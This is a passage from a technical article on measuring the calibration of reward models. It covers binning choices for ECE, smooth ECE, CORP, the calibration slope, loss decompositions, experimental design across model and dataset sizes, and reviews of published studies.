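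Equal-count bins can also hide the region of most interest. With five bins of 200, the top bin would combine the example's 100 most confident predictions with 100 from the 80–90% range. The gap at the top would shrink from 0.09 to around 0.08, and the plot would no longer show the accuracy of the 100 most confident predictions separately.

The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Splitting each bin in the example in half would raise a calibrated model's expected ECE from 0.023 to about 0.033. With a separate bin for every comparison, a calibrated model that always predicts 70% would have an ECE of 0.42. Too few bins can make the ECE too low, because real errors cancel within a bin. Suppose half the pairs in a bin have predictions of 62% and an accuracy of 58%, while the other half have predictions of 68% and an accuracy of 72%. The bin's average prediction and its accuracy are both 65%,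 so it shows no gap. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate that the best number of equal-count bins grows roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so it about doubles when there is eight times as much data.

These choices can change the result considerably. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got very different graphs with 9, 10 and 11 bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how language models state their confidence in words or numbers, found that switching from equal-width to equal-count bins changed the ECE by up to 0.037 on identical predictions. The position of the bin edges was especially important there because the stated confidences clustered on a few round numbers. Reward-model scores are continuous and should cluster less, but 0.037 is almost as large as the whole error in the example.

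A tiny change in predictions can cause a large change in ECE, as the earlier population of 90/10 and 50/50 pairs shows. A model that predicts 70% for every pair has an ECE of zero. Suppose its predictions shift to 70.1% for the 90/10 pairs and 69.9% for the even ones. If a bin edge lies at 70%, the two kinds of pair fall into different bins and the ECE jumps to 0.20. If both kinds fall in the same bin, it stays at zero. Both values are defensible, because the predictions are very close to a calibrated set but now contain enough information to tell the two kinds of pair apart.

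### Methods without fixed bins

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a moving weighted average. At each probability t, they average the differences between outcomes and predictions, giving most weight to predictions near t. The weights follow a bell curve of width s, reflected at 0 and 1 so that the ends of the range are not distorted. The error is the total absolute size of these smoothed differences:

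smooth ECE = ∫ |E[Kₛ(t, p)(y − p)]| dt,

where y is 1 if the person chose the output and 0 if not, and Kₛ is the bell curve. A larger width smooths more and gives a lower error. Błasiok and Nakkiran use the width that equals the resulting error, which a binary search can find, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains. The user therefore has nothing to tune. In the example of the tiny change around 70%, smooth ECE rises only from zero to about 0.013.

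The Python package relplot draws the smoothed curve and computes bootstrap intervals. For reward-model data, the bootstrap must resample both copies of a comparison together. Smoothing across 50% cancels some of the error there, just as a bin that straddles 50% does. A calibrated model will still have a smooth ECE above zero on a finite test set because of chance.

Dimitriadis and colleagues choose the bins from the data. Their method, CORP, sorts the predictions from lowest to highest and begins with each outcome in its own bin. It merges any bin that has a higher choice frequency than the next one up, and repeats this until the frequencies never decrease from one bin to the next. If five outcomes in order of prediction are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, it merges the second and third and returns 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. In their simulations, the resulting curve was closer to the true curve than the one from conventional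 binning at every sample size they tried.

CORP assumes that the choice frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises. This is reasonable when the test data resemble the training data, but less safe for text that exploits a reward model's flaws, where accuracy might actually fall at the largest score differences. CORP would turn such a decline into a flat line, so it's worth drawing an ordinary binned plot too. Roelofs and colleagues' estimator relies on the same assumption. It starts with a few equal-count bins and adds more as long as the frequencies still rise from bin to bin. It had the least bias in their realistic simulations, while the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models.

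In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) raise the same problem of choosing widths, for smoothing as well as for bins, and use plots of cumulative differences instead. Such a plot sorts the comparisons by prediction and draws the running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by n. A calibrated model's line stays close to zero. In the example, with comparisons sorted by confidence, the line would fall to −0.043, most steeply at the right, where the model is most overconfident. This plot is less familiar than a reliability plot, but it doesn't require choosing how to group the data.

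### The calibration slope

The calibration slope is the number a for which σ(aΔ) best fits the held-out choices, meaning that it minimises

−(1/n) Σ log σ(a · (r(chosen) − r(rejected))).

This is a logistic regression with one coefficient and no bins. Such regressions usually include an intercept, but here it would represent a tendency to choose whichever output is listed first. Entering every pair in both orders makes the intercept zero.

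A slope of 1 means that the score differences have the right scale overall. A slope below 1 means they are too large and the model is overconfident, while a slope above 1 means they are too small and it is underconfident. Assigning each comparison its bin's mean confidence gives a slope of 0.70 in the example, with a standard error of 0.064. (Fitting the regression as if the 2,000 rows were independent would wrongly give a standard error of 0.045.) One extra point of score difference therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.70, or about 2.0, instead of the 2.7 the formula predicts.

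The slope is 4.7 standard errors below 1, which is much clearer evidence of miscalibration than the ECE's 2.4 standard deviations. The slope is more sensitive because it measures only one kind of error, a wrong overall scale. A model that is overconfident about some pairs and underconfident about others can still have a slope of exactly 1. The slope and the plot are therefore most useful together, because the plot shows whether the overall tendency measured by the slope holds across the range.

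### Splitting the loss into calibration and discrimination

Papers often report a reward model's log loss on held-out data. This loss depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is the model's ability to separate pairs with a clear favourite from pairs that are close to even. A lower loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

The split is easiest to derive for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Suppose a model predicts p for every pair in a group, and people choose the output in question with frequency q. The group's average score is

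q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Since q(1 − q) = ¼ − (q − ½)², averaging over groups with weights w gives

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ½)² + ¼.

The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination and grows as the groups' choice frequencies move away from 50%. The third is the score of a model that always predicts 50%. In the example, the score is 0.0024 − 0.0366 + 0.25 = 0.2158. Miscalibration adds only 0.0024 to the score, even though the model is clearly overconfident.

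Log loss splits in the same way. With natural logarithms, the loss in a group is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) = KL(q‖p) + H(q),

where KL(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, and H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the loss that remains even with the right prediction. The discrimination term is log 2 − H(q), and a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2. The example's log loss is 0.0105 − 0.0780 + 0.6931 = 0.6256.

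A model's log loss can therefore fall while its calibration gets worse, if its discrimination improves by more. Each of the two invented models below uses a single confidence for all pairs.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 80% |
| Log loss | 0.647 | 0.545 |
| Miscalibration term | 0 | 0.044 |
| Discrimination term | 0.046 | 0.193 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |

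The larger model predicts choices better by any ordinary standard, and its log loss is 0.10 lower. But it is badly overconfident, while the smaller model is perfectly calibrated.

These formulas are exact only if all predictions within a group are the same. With real scores they vary inside each bin, and the terms no longer add up exactly. Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this by computing three average losses: S for the original predictions, S_C for predictions corrected by their merging algorithm, and S_R for a constant prediction equal to the overall frequency, which is 50% with both orders entered. Then

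S = (S − S_C) − (S_R − S_C) + S_R,

where the first bracket is miscalibration and the second discrimination. The identity is exact for the Brier score, log loss and any other proper score, meaning one that rewards honest probabilities, and neither bracket can be negative. The algorithm fits its correction to the test data, however, so chance inflates the miscalibration term here too.

In their rain forecasts, a leading European weather model was better at separating wet days from dry ones than a reference forecast based on past climate (0.044 against 0.032), but its miscalibration term was higher (0.066 against 0.022). As a result, its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than both the reference forecast's 0.234 and the 0.244 from always predicting the average frequency of rain.

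A lower ECE can be just as misleading as a lower log loss. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a reward model's training data, which pushed the model's predictions towards 50%. Its ECE on RewardBench fell from 0.183 to 0.086, but its accuracy at picking the better output fell by about 6% on held-out data from the original dataset.

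## Setting up a comparison across model and dataset sizes

Two published reward models almost always differ in more than size. They may start from different language models and use different training data, learning rates and stopping rules, and any of these can change calibration. To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train their own set of models and hold everything else fixed.

### The grid

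The basic design is a grid of separately trained reward models, with model sizes as rows and training-set sizes as columns. Gleave and Irving drew reliability plots for such a grid, using models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, also varied both sizes but reported accuracy. A grid can show whether the effect of one size depends on the other. For example, a large model might be overconfident after training on 1,000 comparisons but well calibrated after 100,000, and a study that used only the full dataset would miss this.

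The sizes should grow by a constant factor, such as four, because the gains from each doubling are small. In *WebGPT*, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8%. Shen and colleagues found gains of 2.4–4.7% per doubling on the dataset that benefited most. Even a comparison with four model sizes, five dataset sizes and five random seeds takes 100 training runs.

Bai and colleagues studied the effect of dataset size with a method that takes less compute. They trained each model for one epoch at a fixed learning rate and measured accuracy along the way. Since no comparison repeats, the model after 10,000 comparisons is the same as if the dataset had ended there. This method doesn't work if the learning rate falls during the run, as it does in the recipe for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series of open reward models. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has not yet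 had the small final updates that a complete run on less data would include.

### What each control rules out

It is safer to compare sizes within one model family, because calibration can differ between families for reasons other than size. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers and found that neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration between families. They suspected that architecture played a large part. Shen and colleagues' three sizes came from three separate projects (OPT, TinyLlama and Llama 2), so a difference between their smallest and largest models could be due to the family. It is also safer to start from base models than from chat versions, because the chat version of Llama 2 had already been trained on part of Bai and colleagues' public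 data, which Shen and colleagues then used to train and test reward models.

The training sets should be nested, each containing all the smaller ones, so that moving along a row only adds data. Comparisons should be added in random order, because adding them in order of collection would change the content of the data as well as the amount. In Bai and colleagues' data, harmlessness comparisons made up 49% of the first batch but 27% of all three batches combined, and the researchers believe the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved along the way. Repeating the study with several random orders also guards against an unrepresentative smallest subset, which every larger set would contain.

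A recent study by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used nesting. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, adding prompts in a fixed order. All models were trained on the comparisons in the same sequence and evaluated on the same prompts. Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered only two prompts. The results therefore describe the effect of adding prompts, which may differ from that of adding comparisons per prompt. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the researchers measured the quality of the selected outputs, not calibration. The design would still suit a calibration study well. In the version with random labels, the true preference probability of every pair is known, so a tester could check each prediction against it.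 This would measure calibration to the large model's preferences, not to people's.

Every combination of model size and dataset size should be tested on the same held-out comparisons, so that differences in their results cannot come from some having easier test pairs. None of the test prompts should appear in any of the training sets.

Each model size needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the seed determines the starting values of the new final layer and often the order of the data. Gleave and Irving trained five seeds per size and reported accuracies of 60.7% ± 2.1 for the smallest model, 61.8% ± 3.0 for the middle one and 64.8% ± 1.6 for the largest (95% confidence intervals). These intervals imply a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.4 points between single runs. The sampling error from their 50,719 test comparisons is only about 0.2 points, so a larger test set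 would hardly have helped. With one run per size, the middle model could easily have scored below the smallest.

**The learning rate needs to be tuned for each size.** A rate that is too low leaves the score differences small and the model underconfident, while one that is too high can make it overconfident. If all sizes share one rate, an apparent effect of size may only reflect how well that rate suits each size. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same rate for models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. During development, *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained its 8-billion-parameter models at a quarter of the rate used for the other sizes. The training method affects the best rate even more. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the best rate on one dataset was 20 times higher for LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, than for training the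 whole network.

The tuning should minimise log loss on a validation set that is separate from the test set. Log loss includes a calibration term, so this slightly favours calibrated settings. But training minimises log loss anyway, and a developer with no interest in calibration might well choose it. Ideally each cell would be tuned separately, since a small dataset allows few updates and may need a higher learning rate.

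A comparison across sizes needs a fixed rule for epochs and stopping. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports overfitting after more than one epoch, so giving small datasets extra epochs could produce differences that look like effects of dataset size. Gleave and Irving used a fixed rule, keeping the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, but accuracy ignores the scale of the scores. Once accuracy levels off, their rule picks almost at random among checkpoints that may differ a lot in confidence. Stopping at the lowest validation log loss avoids this.

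Even if every model trains for one epoch, 16 times as much data means 16 times as many updates. Minderer and colleagues separated the effects of data and training length for image classifiers by varying the number of pretraining images with the number of steps fixed, and vice versa. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration, while longer training made the models more accurate and worse calibrated. A reward-model study could add a few runs that train on a quarter of the data for four epochs. These runs would have as many updates as one epoch on the full dataset, though repeating the data can itself cause overconfidence.

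### How the results can mislead

Choosing settings by calibration error hides the effect under study. If low learning rates make a model underconfident and high ones make it overconfident, nearly every model will have a low ECE at some rate in between. A researcher who picks that rate for each size will find that size makes no difference to calibration. Capping ECE during tuning, as *RewardUQ* does, causes a milder form of the same problem.

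Small models can also have a low ECE because their predictions rarely stray far from 50%. In *RewardUQ*, a 0.6-billion-parameter model's predictions clustered around 50%, and both it and a 4-billion-parameter model had an ECE below 0.1. If a model's confidence never exceeds 55%, it cannot be overconfident by more than 5 points unless it does worse than chance. A larger model that makes predictions with 90% confidence could be overconfident by up to 40 points on those predictions without doing worse than chance.

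ECE can also fall with size just because accuracy rises towards a level of confidence that stays high. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found this in language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task. Larger models were more accurate but no better at expressing doubt, so the gap between their confidence and accuracy would widen again on a harder test.

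Changing the source of the data along with its amount confounds quantity with quality. *RewardUQ* used training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, but each came from a different source, so differences in their results cannot be attributed to size. The effect of the source can be large. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three web forums, and its RewardBench score was 69.0 with Quora, 77.0 with Reddit and 84.4 with Stack Exchange. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 comparisons from one dataset could give better results than training on 140,000 from another. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), training on several preference datasets at once typically made calibration worse than training on one, even where accuracy was comparable. Someone who enlarged a dataset by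 merging it with others might therefore wrongly conclude that more data harms calibration.

Pooling all the pairs in a benchmark can cancel out calibration errors if a model is underconfident in one category and overconfident in another, as in the earlier mix of 90/10 and 50/50 pairs. *RewardUQ* avoids this by computing the ECE within each main category of RewardBench and then averaging. But an average across categories can still hide opposite trends. In Wang and colleagues' study, log loss fell steadily with more training data on tests of spotting flawed answers, but levelled off or rose on tests of subjective preference. Calibration can also differ sharply between tasks. In the study of stated confidence, one 7-billion-parameter model needed almost no correction on science questions, but on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the best correction divided its log-odds by about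 nine.

### Label noise

Shen and colleagues ran the label-noise experiment described earlier on four public datasets: HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues' data), UltraFeedback, SafeRLHF and LMSYS, which contains votes from a chatbot comparison site. They swapped the chosen and rejected outputs in each training pair with a fixed probability, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out data from the same dataset. The worse model that got a better (lower) ECE was the chat version of Llama 2 trained on UltraFeedback.

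Simple arithmetic explains why the noise pulls predictions towards 50%. If a share q of people prefer A and each label has a probability f of being swapped, A wins in the noisy data with frequency

q′ = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q) = ½ + (1 − 2f)(q − ½).

With f = 0.3, every frequency moves 60% of the way to one half, so 90% becomes 66% and a unanimous preference becomes 70%. Log loss is lowest when predictions match these frequencies, so training moves the model's predictions towards them. Accuracy falls much less, because the preferred output still wins more than half the time as long as f is below one half.

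The ECE fell because the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and the noise lowered its confidence. If the original had been calibrated on that test set, the noise would have made it underconfident and raised its ECE. The invented figures below show why noise is a poor way to fix overconfidence.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training labels | 90% | 72% | 0.18 | 0.72 |
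| 30% of labels swapped | 66% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Clean labels, scores multiplied by 0.43 | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.59 |

Here the noise improves log loss as well as ECE, because the first model is so overconfident that its log loss is worse than that of a constant 50% prediction (0.69). Rescaling the first model's scores removes the overconfidence without losing any accuracy. Noise could also distort a study of dataset size. If the larger datasets are noisier, perhaps because their collectors were less selective, their models may have a lower ECE on a benchmark for that reason alone.

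### How many test comparisons to use

For a gap of g to equal two standard errors in a bin where the model predicts p, the bin needs about

n = 4p(1 − p)/g²

comparisons. A 3-point gap near 80% takes 4 × 0.8 × 0.2/0.03², or about 710.

| Prediction | 1-point gap | 3-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9,600 | 1,070 | 380 |
| 80% | 6,400 | 710 | 260 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 210 | 80 |

These are minimum figures. If the true gap is 3 points, the gap measured with 710 comparisons in the bin will exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,400 comparisons, so if the bin holds a tenth of the test set, the whole set needs 14,000. The requirement grows by another 30% if each conversation contributes four comparisons to the bin and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1.

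### Comparing two models with a paired bootstrap

When two models face the same test set, the tester should resample the same prompts for both:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set.
2. Collect all the comparisons that belong to each drawn prompt, with both models' predictions. A prompt drawn twice counts twice.
3. Compute the log loss, ECE and calibration slope of each model, using the same rule for the bins, and subtract one model's figures from the other's.
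4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Pairing helps because the two models share much of their sampling error. An unusual set of labels tends to hurt both, and subtracting one result from the other cancels the shared error. If each model's calibration slope has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the difference has a standard error of 0.039, compared with 0.071 if the prompts are resampled separately for each model. Intervals for the difference in ECE need more caution, because chance inflates the ECE of a well-calibrated model more than that of a poorly calibrated one.

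This procedure treats the trained models as fixed, so its interval omits the variation between seeds, which was the larger source of error in Gleave and Irving's accuracy figures. To include that variation, the tester can also draw seeds with replacement at each repetition, although five seeds give only a rough estimate of it. The tester should compute the metrics separately for each seed's model, because averaging the seeds' predictions first creates an ensemble. An ensemble's predictions are less extreme than those of its members, so it may be calibrated differently.

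### What to report

For each cell of the grid, and for each category of test data, a study should report:

- accuracy
- log loss
- ECE, with its confidence interval and the binning rule
- the calibration slope
- the spread of the predictions, for example the average confidence and the share of predictions above 90%.

Together these figures distinguish several explanations for a falling ECE. If log loss falls and the slope approaches 1 while the predictions stay as spread out as before, calibration has probably improved. If the predictions have clustered around 50% and accuracy has dropped, noisier labels are a likely cause. If average confidence is unchanged and accuracy has risen to match it, the model predicts preferences more accurately, but its uncertainty estimates have not improved.

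Minderer and colleagues also recommend comparing models after rescaling their confidence, because average over- or underconfidence can hide more consistent differences between them. When the researchers plotted calibration error against accuracy, several families of image classifiers overlapped, and the families separated clearly only after the researchers corrected each model's overall confidence.

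## What studies across model and dataset sizes have found

The claim that reward models become better calibrated as model size and training data increase dates from 2022. Later studies cover larger models and far more data, but they mostly measure quantities related to calibration, such as log loss or agreement with correct answers.

### The original evidence

Gleave and Irving based the claim on a grid of reliability plots for models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on up to 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The lines generally lay close to the diagonal, and calibration was better in the larger models and in those trained on more data. Differences between model families cannot explain this result, because all the models started from small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model trained on the same web text.

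Gleave and Irving base this conclusion only on plots. They report no significance test and no ECE or calibration slope for any cell of the grid, so they do not say how large the improvement was.

Sampling error in the Reddit test is probably not the explanation. With 50,719 test comparisons split evenly into ten bins, chance would shift a calibrated model's points by about half a percentage point on average. But the most confident bins hold fewer comparisons, so they are noisier. A calibrated model that is right 61% of the time can make at most about 27% of its predictions with 90% confidence or more, and probably makes far fewer. The line for news summaries comes from only 2,284 comparisons, so chance would shift its points by 2 to 3 percentage points on average even if the bins were equally full.

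Differences between training runs are a bigger concern because accuracy varied so much with the random seed. If two runs are equally confident but one is 2 points less accurate, it is also 2 points more overconfident. A small improvement between neighbouring cells of the grid could therefore be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for a steady trend across the whole grid.

On news summaries, accuracy was 58.7% for the smallest model, 61.4% for the middle one and 65.9% for the largest. It rose less on Reddit summaries, from 60.7% for the smallest model to 64.8% for the largest. The gap between the smallest and largest models is about four standard errors on both kinds of text, which is evidence that model size affects accuracy. The smallest and middle models are statistically indistinguishable.

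### Accuracy across seven model sizes

Bai and colleagues covered a much wider range with their chat models. They trained seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. Every model first trained on comparisons that the researchers had built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then went through the crowdworkers' comparisons once. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of both model size and dataset size. For the helpfulness data they fitted the formula

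accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the dataset adds about 1 percentage point and doubling the model adds about half a point. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest.

A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the largest model has to be about 6 percentage points more confident than the smallest to stay calibrated. A larger model's higher confidence is therefore not by itself a sign of overconfidence.

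The formula does not fit every dataset. Bai and colleagues also trained models on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, the source of Gleave and Irving's data. The learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries. Gleave and Irving's largest model is between those sizes, so extending their trend to larger models would be risky, even on the same kind of data.

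### Calibration and the mix of training data

Bai and colleagues found a log-linear trend in accuracy, but their calibration results are narrower. They tested calibration by plotting accuracy against score difference. Models trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

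In discussing these plots, Bai and colleagues compare the two kinds of data but not the model sizes. In an appendix, they report that larger reward models were more robust in reinforcement-learning tests, and describe this as "in agreement with calibration studies" earlier in the paper. That suggests the larger models were also better calibrated, but Bai and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

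Calibration was slightly worse with the mixture, even though it held about 46% more comparisons than the helpfulness data alone (about 140,000 against 96,000). The additional comparisons came from the separate harmlessness task. Each model was tested on the same kind of comparisons it was trained on, so some of the difference may come from the tests. Still, the result suggests that the number of comparisons is not the only property of a dataset that matters.

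Training on the mixture reduced accuracy less in larger models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. The underconfidence might also shrink with size, but they report no test of this.

Calibration also got worse at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training comparisons between good replies. Such pairs are harder to judge. Their final reward model for chat was right on 74% of test pairs from their original chat model, 70% of those from a system that used a reward model to pick the best of several replies, and 67% of those from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They collected new comparisons from their latest policies roughly every week, partly in the hope of improving calibration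 at high scores. If they are right about the cause, a modest number of comparisons between good replies could improve calibration there more than a large number of ordinary ones.

### Calibration error in newer models

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, reports ECE for a much larger range of sizes than Gleave and Irving's grid. The researchers used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They trained these models on three datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. ECE was mostly below 0.10, and they describe no steady trend with size.

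Several features of the design could hide such a trend, mainly the cap on ECE during tuning. The researchers discarded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on about 1,000 validation comparisons, and chance alone can easily produce an ECE of 0.02 in a sample that small. Sizes could therefore differ only slightly on familiar data. The errors of up to 0.10 on RewardBench may mostly reflect how well calibration carried over to new prompts and responses.

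Model size also means something different in this study, because two of the four methods leave the language model unchanged and train only a small component that takes the model's internal representation of the text as input. A larger language model gives this component better representations to learn from, but the component itself stays small. The other two methods adapt the language model itself, and the researchers ran them only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Three of the four methods also average the scores of several versions of the model, which tends to make predictions less extreme. The results may therefore not apply to single, fully trained reward models like those Gleave and Irving tested.

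### Are larger models more overconfident?

*RewardUQ* makes two statements about size and overconfidence that seem to conflict. In its reliability plots, smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, but were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were more certain. Yet the paper says its overall ranking score improved less and less with size because of the "higher overconfidence of larger models".

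Confidence means different things in the two statements. For the ranking score, each model gives a range for each output's score, and a prediction counts as confident if the two ranges do not overlap. If one output scores 1.0 ± 0.05 and the other 0.8 ± 0.05, the prediction is confident in this sense, but the score difference of 0.2 gives a preference probability of only 55%. A model could make many such predictions and still be perfectly calibrated.

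The ranking score is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the shares of right and wrong predictions, CT is the share that are both confident and right, and CF the share that are both confident and wrong. The second term is a penalty for confident errors, and it can grow even when those errors become rarer, as in these invented figures.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
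| Right predictions (T) | 70% | 85% |
| Confident and right (CT) | 30% | 50% |
| Confident and wrong (CF) | 6% | 5% |
| Penalty for confident errors | 0.136 | 0.156 |
| Ranking score | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The larger model makes fewer confident errors, but its total errors fall by a larger proportion, so a larger share of its errors are confident. Something similar may have happened in the study. In the detailed results, the share of confident errors fell as models grew, but more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose. That is weak evidence that larger models are more overconfident, and it doesn't show that their predicted preference probabilities are too extreme.

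At 32 billion parameters, the largest size in the range, one method gave much less reliable upper and lower bounds on its predicted probabilities. The method was an ensemble of small networks on top of an unchanged Qwen3 model. The researchers suspect overfitting. The problem appeared only with this method and affected the bounds, not the predictions themselves.

The small models' slight overconfidence hardly affects their ECE because it occurs in so few predictions. Suppose a small model makes 95% of its predictions at 54% confidence and is right 54% of the time, and makes the other 5% at 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.005. Now suppose a larger model makes half its predictions at 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, and makes the other half at 85% confidence but is right 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.025, five times as high, although its confident predictions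 are off by 5 points instead of 10.

### Calibration and accuracy on a leaderboard

Thies and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard to see whether more accurate reward models are also better calibrated. They turned the scores of each prompt's four responses into probabilities using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two items. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% that each response is the best. They sorted the probabilities for all four responses into ten bins and computed the ECE. They excluded two models whose training method does not produce Bradley–Terry scores, and a category of questions with several correct answers.

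Calibration correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting responses that fail to address the question.

This correlation does not show that larger models are better calibrated. Larger models often score higher on benchmarks, but Thies and colleagues do not analyse the models by size, and leaderboard entries also differ in their training data and methods. Some of the correlation may also arise because higher accuracy narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence. The labels record which response is correct, so even a strong correlation does not establish that accurate models predict human choices well.

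### Log loss with millions of comparisons

Wang and colleagues used a much larger dataset, with about 15 million training pairs from the question-and-answer websites of Stack Exchange. They treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs for one epoch and tracked log loss on 12 test sets from other sources. They did not report calibration error. Log loss reflects calibration, but it also depends on how well a model separates clear pairs from close ones. The results differed by type of test.

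| Type of test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed or off-topic answers (3 sets) | Loss fell with more data | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Questions with a correct answer (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Fell slightly on some, rose on harder ones | Loss fell across the board |
| Subjective preference (3 sets) | No improvement with more data | No improvement | No improvement |

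The last row is the most relevant to human choices. Its three test sets contain votes from users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena, judgments by trained annotators, and judgments by GPT-4. On these tests the loss soon levelled off or rose as training went on. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models performed similarly, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model performed quite differently from both.

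One possible explanation is growing overconfidence. If the score differences kept growing during training while accuracy stayed the same, log loss would rise. A further analysis by Wang and colleagues makes this unlikely as the whole story, although they designed it for another purpose. They wanted to know how much the results depended on style, so they fitted the test choices with

P(A preferred to B) = σ(αΔ + β·Z),

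where Z measures the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The number α plays the same role as the calibration slope, so fitting it to the test data corrects any general over- or underconfidence.

After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgments, where it was still slightly worse. More training data still brought no improvement. So neither a general growth in overconfidence nor these features of style fully explains the flat trend. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict between what Stack Exchange voters reward and what these annotators like. For example, the model came to prefer shorter answers than some of the annotators did. On held-out Stack Exchange pairs, accuracy improved with both data and model size. More data may therefore have improved the model's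 predictions of Stack Exchange voters' preferences but not of anyone else's.

The reliance on length faded as training continued. Early on, one model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. The first figure stayed about the same while the second rose steadily, which shows that a model can use extra data mainly to learn the exceptions to a crude rule. The gap between the two figures is not a calibration error, because the pairs are grouped by which answer people chose.

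The 72-billion-parameter model's training loss fell gradually with the logarithm of the amount of data until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences. A trend fitted to the first 10 million pairs would not have predicted it.

### Using forum votes as a starting point

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training a model on forum votes helps when it is then trained on an ordinary preference dataset. The table gives accuracy in predicting Chatbot Arena votes after the researchers adjusted for style.

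| Preference dataset | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, forum votes first | 72 billion | 72 billion, forum votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs) | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

A tenfold increase in model size added between 1.4 and 3.1 points. Training first on forum votes added between 0.6 and 1.9 points, so the forum data was useful even though it had not by itself lowered the loss on subjective tests. The effect of dataset size is harder to judge because the three datasets come from different sources. UltraFeedback has about 14 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, yet it gave nearly the same accuracy.

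Even the best model in the table predicts such votes correctly less than 70% of the time, so its average confidence in those predictions should also be below 70%, however well it does on questions with correct answers.

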